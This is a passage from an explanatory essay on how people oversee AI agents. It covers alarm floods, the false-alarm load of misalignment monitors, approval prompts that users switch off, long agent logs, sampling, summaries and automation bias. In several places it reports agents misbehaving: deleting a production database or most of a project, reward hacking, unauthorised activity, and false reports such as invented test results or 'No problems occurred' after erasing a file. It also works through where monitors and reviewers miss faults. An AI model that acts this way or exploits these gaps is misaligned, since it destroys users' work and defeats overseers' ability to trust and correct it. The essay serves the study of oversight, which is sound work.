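| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 1.1% | About 78 of 100 | About 1,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.007% | About 10 of 10 | About 7 |

From the top row to the bottom, the catch rate drops sharply, but the number of faults that get through falls from 225 to 10. The reviewer also interrupts far less sound work. A low catch rate is no reason to prefer a less reliable agent, because on these assumptions the more reliable one causes much less harm.

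In the bottom row, however, nearly all the safety comes from the agent rather than the reviewer. A company that assumes reviewers will still catch 78% of faults would expect about two faults to get through instead of ten.

The improvement is also smaller than the drop in the agent's error rate. When that rate falls tenfold, from one fault in 100 to one in 1,000, the number of faults that get past reviewers falls by a factor of only about 2.9. If people then give the agent three times as much work, slightly more faults get past reviewers than before the agent improved. If they give it more important work, each of those faults may also do more damage.

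The figures in the table hold only if the remaining faults are as easy to recognise as the earlier ones. If developers have removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, d' will fall too. At one fault in 1,000, a drop in d' from 1.5 to 1 would cut the catch rate from 22% to about 4%.

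## Too many alerts and too much to read

Reviewers can only catch faults in the steps they look at, and nobody can look at every step when agents take thousands an hour. Companies therefore have software pick out suspicious steps and alert a person to each one. If the software sends too many alerts, people stop responding to them properly. Without the software, people decide for themselves which steps to skip.

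Refineries and chemical plants had this problem long before AI agents existed. Engineers there call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than a person can assess them. Two widely used guides, EEMUA 191 from an association of companies that run industrial plants and ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation, set the threshold at about 10 alarms in 10 minutes for each operator. At that rate, an operator has about one minute to read each alarm, work out its cause and respond. EEMUA 191 recommends an average of no more than about one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation.

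### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators shut down every unit except the one that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. According to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a note on the accident by the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, a low-level alarm in that unit led several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut, but the control room display showed it as open.

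Pumps kept filling a vessel with flammable liquid that had no way out. FABIG's *Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven, UK, 24 July 1994* explains that the flare system, which burns off excess gas, was not built to handle this. An outlet pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded. According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, the blast had the force of four tonnes of high explosive and injured 26 people, and only luck prevented deaths.

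The unit had been in trouble for several hours by then, so the operators had time to find the closed valve. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from the British safety regulator that investigated the accident, reports that the control room made this difficult because the screens gave no overview of the process and the excessive number of alarms made the operators less effective. The full investigation report counted 275 alarms for two operators in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Split equally, that is about 125 alarms per operator every ten minutes, more than twelve times the threshold for a flood.

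The alarms did not start the accident. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant made without assessing its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when it needed to shut down. Many of the alarms were probably accurate, since vessels were overfilling. But dozens of accurate alarms about high levels can make it hard to notice their common cause, which here was that liquid was going in and not coming out.

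The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends documenting the response each alarm requires and limiting the number of alarms to what one operator can effectively monitor. Both recommendations also apply to people who review AI agents. An alert that reads "unusual command", with no guidance on what to check, can easily take more than a minute to resolve.

### When most alarms are false

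Hospitals also have the problem that most alarms require no action. In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. They counted an alarm as requiring action if it was correct and called for treatment or a consultation. By that standard, 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% of those on the ordinary ward required no action.

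For alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, nurses took longer to respond if the same patient's monitor had given many unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so workload could explain part of the delay, since a patient whose monitor keeps sounding may have a nurse who is busier than usual.

Laboratory experiments support the simpler explanation that people learn how unreliable the alarms are. James Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995 that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. Psychologists call this probability matching. It saves effort, but people who can't tell true alarms from false ones ignore the same proportion of both.

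### What a small error rate does to a million actions

Automated monitors for agents can produce far more false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

- Real alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90.
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999.
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%.

A reviewer has to open about 112 alerts for each harmful action found. Reviewing every alert, at five minutes each, takes 841 hours, or about 21 working weeks. A reviewer who matched probabilities, opening alerts only at the rate they turn out to be harmful, would open about 90 and probably find one harmful action or none.

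Only seventeen agents, each acting once every ten seconds, would take a million actions in a week. The monitor would then produce an alert every minute, day and night, which is right at the industrial threshold for one operator.

The monitor's false alarm rate makes far more difference to the reviewer than its catch rate. The table keeps the catch rate at 90%.

| False alarm rate | False alerts | Total alerts | Share that are real |
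|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 4,090 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 190 | 47% |

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would add only nine real alerts to the ten thousand in the top row. Catching nine more harmful actions could still be worth a lot, but it would not make the number of alerts manageable.

These error rates are realistic. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tested detectors for reward hacking, in which a coding model takes a shortcut to pass the tests instead of solving the problem. At a 1% false alarm rate, one detector caught 92% of the shortcuts overall and 71% of those on problems where the model could edit the tests. Another caught 98% overall.

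A monitor can look easier to work with in published results than it will be in practice, because test collections usually contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary work does. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking and raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Two in five alerts were real, a proportion that a review team could probably handle. If reward hacking were 100 times rarer and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, there would be at least 150 false alarms for every real catch.

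### How companies reduce the pile

One solution is to have a second monitor check the first one's alerts. If the second monitor also catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, it passes on 81 of the 90 real alerts and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. A person then has about 181 alerts to read instead of 10,089, and about 45% of them are real. However, the two monitors together miss nine more harmful actions than the first one alone. In practice, the improvement would be smaller, because different monitors often flag the same harmless actions.

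OpenAI uses a layered system of this kind for its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. The first is activation probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. The next three are a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

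People apparently saw very few alerts from an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the system analysed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in five months. About 1,000 runs triggered moderate alerts that required human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. Reviewers therefore had about seven alerts a day and could give each one careful attention. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system examined runs only after they had ended. Reviewers could therefore investigate an action but not stop it.

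A short review queue can mean either that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely flags it when they do. If people review at most one run in 20,000, someone has to plant known faults or read some of the runs that the monitor passed to find out which is true.

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code handles most alerts without involving a person. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. A false alarm therefore uses some computing time and may lead to a clumsier solution, but it usually doesn't require human attention. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block. With thousands of sessions a day, a team reviewing each of those blocks by hand would soon fall behind.

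### Turning off the prompts

Users of a coding agent can face something like an alarm flood too. If the request "refactor the authentication module" triggers 30 approval prompts in ten minutes, the user gets prompts at three times the industrial threshold while trying to do other work. Unlike refinery operators, users can usually turn the prompts off.

According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, such as Python or Node. In practice, allowing Python is nearly equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords and send them to a stranger.

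Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removes most of the protection. If they are shares of only those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all users wrote one that does so.

Other shortcuts are even more common. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The catch rate for approval prompts therefore overstates how much they protect people. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they were typical users and dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, people would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall, because a quarter of sessions start without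 prompts.

Some of these choices are sensible. Letting an agent run a project's tests without asking removes dozens of pointless prompts, which should leave reviewers more attention for the others. But permissions tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that the products they examined have no principled way to narrow it again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database because its configuration gave it write access to live systems during a development task.

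The button's wording can also hide how much it permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for a script that replaces one word in one file. The user could choose "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", where "sed -i" is a general command for editing files in place. Someone who wants to approve one small edit can easily let Codex make other in-place edits without asking.

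The same study collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files or of weaknesses that could let them do so. Automatic approval was a contributing cause in 80 of them. Users had accepted that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that mention recovery, 40% describe damage that nobody could fully undo.

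The 80 reports are 28% of the 290, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts bypassed. The two figures aren't comparable, so their similarity doesn't show that turning prompts off adds hardly any risk. The reports cover 13 products over two years, people choose which incidents to publicise, and 83 of the 290 describe a flaw with no demonstrated harm. Nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were with and without prompts, so the reports can't give a rate of harm for either.

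### How long a record takes to read

People who skip the prompts can still read the record afterwards, which works for short runs. Adults read English nonfiction at an average of about 240 words a minute, according to a 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert, so the record of the shop's refunds takes about half a minute to read. A record of 100,000 words takes about seven hours.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median length was 33 steps in one group of runs and nine in another. They left out seven runs with records longer than 200,000 characters because they thought neither a person nor a model could read them in one pass. They also mention a simulation of a vending machine business in which single runs exceed 20 million tokens.

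| Record | Approximate length | Reading time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| The refund example | 120 words | Half a minute |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues' length limit | 33,000 words | 2.3 hours |
| A novel-length record | 100,000 words | 6.9 hours |
| The vending simulation | 15 million words | 1,040 hours, or half a working year |

The last row is based on three-quarters of a word per token and may include text that the model processed more than once. The other times are probably too low, because code and logs take longer to read than prose, and checking a claim takes longer than reading it.

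Longer runs also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has an independent one in 10,000 chance of a fault, a six-step run has about a 0.06% chance of containing at least one, and a 5,000-step run has about a 39% chance. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) likewise links persistence to more chances of failure. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught, and it paused access.

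People who are short of time often read the end of a record, where the results are. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the original fault typically came much earlier, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median distance from the fault to its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 100,000-word record, that distance would take more than four and a half hours to read. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages may be off. But in 37 of the 88 runs that people had also annotated, the model traced the fault to an earlier step than the one they had marked as decisive.

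In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In one example from the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Of the 201 events in the log, only the name change and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who saw just those two events would understand most of what went wrong.

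After a serious incident, a company may have to search far more data than people can read. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes of data after unauthorised activity by its agents, and had notified more than 100 organisations. If only a thousandth of that data were readable text, one person would need about 290,000 working years to read it. Software therefore has to do nearly all of such a search, and people can read only what it selects.

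### More code for the same reviewers

Even short pieces of work become hard to review when there are enough of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

That is reassuring, because if review had become much worse, developers should have reversed a larger share of changes. Better models and automated tests may have kept the quality of the code up even if people read it less carefully. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. A defect that nobody notices, like the gym scheduling error that eleven of twelve programmers failed to fix, can stay in the code for months without affecting the figure. Also, if the number of changes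 doubles and the share reversed stays the same, the total number of reversals doubles too.

Removing approval prompts gives people more finished work to review. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated check complete about 25% more pull requests. These users chose to adopt it, so the check may not have caused the whole increase. One customer, the robotics company Nuro, has agents work overnight and leave finished changes for staff to review in the morning. A reviewer with 40 such changes and two hours to review them would have three minutes for each.

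### Checking a sample

A company that can't read every record can read some of them. How much this achieves depends on how common faults are. Suppose one run in 1,000 is faulty, and a reviewer who reads a faulty run has a 50% chance of noticing. The chance of finding at least one fault in 100 randomly chosen runs is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)^100 ≈ 4.9%.

The reviewer would have to read about 6,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. At ten minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work.

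A clean sample is also easy to misread. If 6% of all runs were faulty, the same reviewer would still find no faults in 100 runs about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore rules out only fault rates above about 6%, which is 60 times the rate in the example. If the reviewer catches less than 50% of faults, it rules out even less.

Reviewers find faults much more often when something helps them choose which runs to read. If a monitor selects a group in which one run in 50 is faulty, reviewers who read 100 of those runs will find at least one fault about 63% of the time. But reviewers who read only what the monitor selects will never learn what it misses. If they also read some runs chosen at random, they may discover a common kind of fault that the monitor overlooks, but probably not a rare one.

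### What summaries save and what they hide

The usual way to handle long records is to summarise them. A reviewer can read about 200 summaries of 500 words each in the seven hours it would take to read one 100,000-word record.

A summary can raise the catch rate even if it leaves out many faults. Suppose a full record contains the evidence of a fault 95% of the time, but a hurried reader has only a 30% chance of reaching it. The reader sees the evidence in about 29% of cases (0.95 × 0.30). If a summary includes the evidence only half the time but the reader reads it 95% of the time, they see the evidence in about 48% of cases. With these figures, the summary is better as long as it includes the evidence more than 30% of the time.

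The drawback of a summary is that everyone who reads it will miss the same faults. If it omits the earlier refund on order 1260, a second reader won't see that refund either. Two hurried readers of the full record may stop in different places, so one can catch what the other missed.

An agent's summary of its own work is especially likely to omit its mistakes, because the agent may not know about them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the file-damage reports that record its reaction. In another 21%, it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People thought these incidents worth publishing, so false reports like this one are probably much rarer in ordinary work.

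The software around an agent can also produce a misleading result. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the text of 58 failed runs from one public collection and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. The software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who read only that answer would not have known about the crash.

The operators at Milford Haven had a similar problem. Their display reduced a valve's state to the word "open", which was wrong. A short status report is most useful when it comes from something that measures the result directly, such as a sensor on the flow of liquid out of the vessel.

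The same approach can apply to agents' file changes. YoloFS, a file system built by the researchers who collected the 290 reports, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. At the end of a session, it lists the files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The list comes from the file system's own log, so it doesn't depend on what the agent noticed or reported. In 112 routine tasks, agents that used YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it and interrupted the user less.

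Such a list shows only the net effect of a session, so it leaves out a file that the agent created and then deleted. It also can't show whether a change was a good idea. An agent can read a password and send it elsewhere without changing any file, so YoloFS also asks the user before a command reads files in their home directory.

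## Automation bias

When software chooses what a reviewer reads, the reviewer can easily repeat its mistakes. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning.

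Either a commission error or an omission error could have let the duplicate refund through. The owner would make a commission error by approving the refund because the shop's agent labeled order 1260 "double charge confirmed", even though the payment lookup shows that the shop has already returned the money. It would be an omission error if the software usually warns about orders that have already been refunded but misses this one, and the owner assumes from the lack of a warning that all is well.

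Complacency, a related problem, is checking too little because one trusts the system. An owner who approves ten large refunds without reading them is complacent even if all ten are correct. Automation bias doesn't require complacency, because someone can read the payment lookup carefully and still trust the agent's decision over their own judgment.

Checking less can be sensible when a check costs more than the loss it prevents. Suppose one refund in 200 is wrong, a wrong refund costs $60, and a check takes a minute of time worth 50 cents. Each check prevents an average loss of at most 30 cents, so it isn't worth doing. With $10,000 bank transfers and the same error rate, the average loss is $50, and skipping the check would be reckless. A missed fault alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer was biased or complacent. We also need to know how reliable the system was, what was at stake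 and what the reviewer looked at.

### The flight simulator experiments

The best-known experiment on automation bias is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker.

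Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. The researchers warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average results from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research.

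| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly, out of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | – |
| Total correct, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The comparison between 41% and 3% is the strongest part of the study because both groups faced the same six events with the same gauges. Students without the aid rarely missed an event, so the events weren't hard to see.

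Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on ordinary events, and about 6 fewer on events where the aid failed. Relying on the aid was therefore worthwhile unless a mistake when it failed was at least 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. In a cockpit, such a mistake could easily be much worse than that, but the students had no reason to think so. Some of what the study counts as bias may have been a reasonable way to divide attention between the joystick and the gauges.

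The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

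Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Asking reviewers how they would handle a suspicious step may therefore reveal little about what they will do when one appears.

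### Training, experience and a second person

Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students to see what might reduce these errors. Some worked alone and others in pairs. Some received the usual training, some were told they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The word "Verify" appeared with each instruction for half the participants.

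None of the interventions reduced omission errors, which averaged 31%. Teaching people about the two kinds of error cut commission errors to 43%, compared with 64% after the usual training. Telling people they must verify, displaying "Verify" and adding a second person had no detectable effect. An approval prompt that only reminds the user to review the command carefully resembles the interventions that failed.

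The result for pairs casts doubt on the common safeguard of adding a second reviewer. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time. These pairs missed far more than that, perhaps because each person left some of the checking to the other. But the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons, which may have limited how much the second person could help. Two people who review the same record separately, without knowing each other's verdicts, might do better. The experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, so it could also have missed a modest benefit from working in pairs.

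Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of the wider research that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's result fits that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the best-trained group followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to attention, and found complacency mainly when people had several tasks to do at once, as users do when they supervise an agent while doing other work.

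Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
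|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested them only on those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the AI was wrong, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. The AI's 30% error rate over the last 40 mammograms is artificially high for a product in clinical use, though it also gave the radiologists more chances to notice a problem.

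Doctors don't always follow AI, however. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. On their own, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases. An AI system flagged every severe case, but using it lowered their misdiagnosis rate only slightly. Most of the errors involved a harder-to-recognise form of the disease, and these persisted despite the AI's correct flags. People can trust a system too little as well as too much, and a measure that simply makes reviewers more sceptical could cause new errors of this kind.

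### Whether better automation makes failures worse

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Reviewers may object less often because faults are rare, and on Bainbridge's account they also become less able to recognise faults.

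Researchers later named the idea the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that members of the group published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system that recommends an action, for instance, is more automated than one that only displays information, and a system that carries out the action is more automated still.

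More automation went with better performance while the system worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the system broke down and people had to take over, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34). Only nine of the 18 experiments measured this second effect, and five found it. Most participants across all the experiments were students.

The trade-off looked steepest when a system went from analysing information to choosing actions, which AI agents do routinely. At that boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown reached −0.90, but this figure appears to rest on only two experiments, so it justifies little more than further study.

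The strongest contrary evidence comes from a nuclear power plant simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested the lumberjack effect there with expert operators doing realistic work. The crews ran test procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the problem no worse than crews with less and, by the researchers' measure, understood the situation better.

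Wickens and colleagues replied that the support system had kept working when the valve failed. Such a system could well help people deal with a broken valve, but the study didn't show what happens when the system itself gives bad advice. They also pointed out that the study had few crews and didn't measure routine performance. Its test of understanding asked which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were. The operators reported feeling less involved when they had more automation.

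The objection about the valve is convincing, and it makes the study a poor test of commission errors. But an agent's reviewer must also notice problems that the agent didn't cause, such as a supplier's website going down, and the nuclear study is encouraging about those. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over. Balfe's *Impact of Automation*, which also studied a complex control setting, found that performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation, and that perceived workload fell in both normal and disrupted conditions. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

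Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis also differ from agent oversight because they involve a system that breaks down, and the operator usually knows that it has stopped working. An agent can finish its task and report a wrong result in the same confident prose as a right one. Experiments in which people receive wrong advice from a system that still appears to work are closer to the reviewer's situation.

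### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it progressively worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

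Physicians' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so physicians agreed with its wrong answer 42% of the time. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone, which was right 90% of the time. In the last three blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than physicians without it. Whether human oversight worked therefore depends on whether the comparison is with the AI alone or with unaided physicians, and the combination did not beat both in any block.

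Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed some. In the last block, the researchers had intentionally used pictures of the heart sound that didn't match the recording, as an extra clue.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and its purpose is to make people think about a case before relying on the AI. This group scored 52% in the last block, while the group that saw the AI's recommendation first scored 65%, even though cognitive forcing should have made wrong recommendations easier to reject.

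The gap may be due to chance. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of forcing in that block runs from a loss of about 27 percentage points to a gain of about 2. The experiment provides little evidence that forcing does harm, but it makes a large benefit very unlikely in this setting.

Results from the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice also show that the advice caused the decline. The participants' initial answers, based on the same recordings and pictures, did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, but they often gave up a correct answer when the AI's advice contradicted it.

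On any single case, giving way was reasonable. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time as advertised, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%.

But a physician who believed those figures should also have expected to disagree with the AI on only about two cases in ten. Once the AI was always wrong, they would disagree on about eight in ten. A simple tally of disagreements would have exposed the malfunction, even though no single disagreement could.

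Many participants seem to have doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in their initial answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question themselves instead of the system. The AI's reliability also fell in the same order for everyone, so fatigue or boredom could have contributed to the loss of confidence.

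### When forcing people to think first has helped

Earlier research on cognitive forcing was more encouraging. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported an online experiment with 199 people who made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. People still accepted many wrong suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

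The two experiments may have had different results because people followed the AI for different reasons. Forcing helps people who would otherwise accept a suggestion without thinking about the case, but it does much less for people who think about the case and then defer to a machine that is supposedly 96% accurate. The physicians also had to judge sounds that many doctors find ambiguous, so they may have seen their own judgment as weak evidence. These explanations are guesses, because the experiments differed in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

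Forming one's own view first is often impractical when reviewing an agent's work. A radiologist or cardiologist can judge a case in a minute or two, but a user who worked out which 40 files to change would have done most of the agent's job. Forming a view first is more feasible for isolated decisions, such as writing down which customers should get a refund before seeing the agent's list.

### Deferring when you don't know

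People who supervise a system that knows more than they do often answer the questions they know and accept the system's answers to the rest. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspect that this strategy explains part of an influential 2022 result, in which people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The result had seemed promising for scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger AI system.

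Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the original attempts at exam-style questions. People who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, averaging 4.5 turns compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all. This pattern is only suggestive evidence that questioning the model at length didn't help, because hard questions tend to produce both long conversations and wrong answers. It also didn't appear in a second task, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read and so rarely knew the answer themselves.

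The rule looks good at first and then fails, as a hypothetical example shows. A person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 60. The weaker model correctly answers 60% of the questions in each group. The stronger model correctly answers all 40 questions the person knows and 90% of the other 60.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on the 40 questions the person knows | 16 | 0 |
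| Model's errors on the other 60 | 24 | 6 |
| Correct answers from the model alone | 60 | 94 |
| Correct answers from the person and model together | 76 | 94 |
| Share of the model's errors that the person catches | 40% | 0% |

The person adds 16 correct answers when working with the weaker model and appears to be a useful supervisor. They add none with the stronger model, because they defer to it on every question it still gets wrong. The combined score still rises from 76 to 94, so anyone who looked only at the score would think oversight had improved.

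The rule is good for getting answers, since nobody could do better without more knowledge or a way to check. It fails as oversight because the person never tests the model on anything they don't already know. If the stronger model deliberately gave six wrong answers to serve its own aim, the person would accept all six.

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether research could fill the gap. They recruited 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers showed participants the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and told them that such answers were usually but not always correct. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

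Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all of its answers and skipping the research, which took each of them about 16 hours.

Participants' own research raised their confidence in the model's wrong answers, though by less than it raised their confidence in its right ones. Someone who interpreted the evidence correctly would, on average, become less sure of a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants said they concluded that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. That inference is sound only if their search would probably have turned up a contradiction if the AI had been wrong. Experts judged that, when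 the model was wrong, only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

The finding about wrong answers depends on only 12 questions. The model may have got some of them wrong because the available material is misleading, in which case careful research could mislead people too. Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose participants without expertise, and note that experts might do better. But a user who hands a task to an agent because they can't do it themselves is in much the same position as these freelancers.

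### Whether reliance erodes the skill to review

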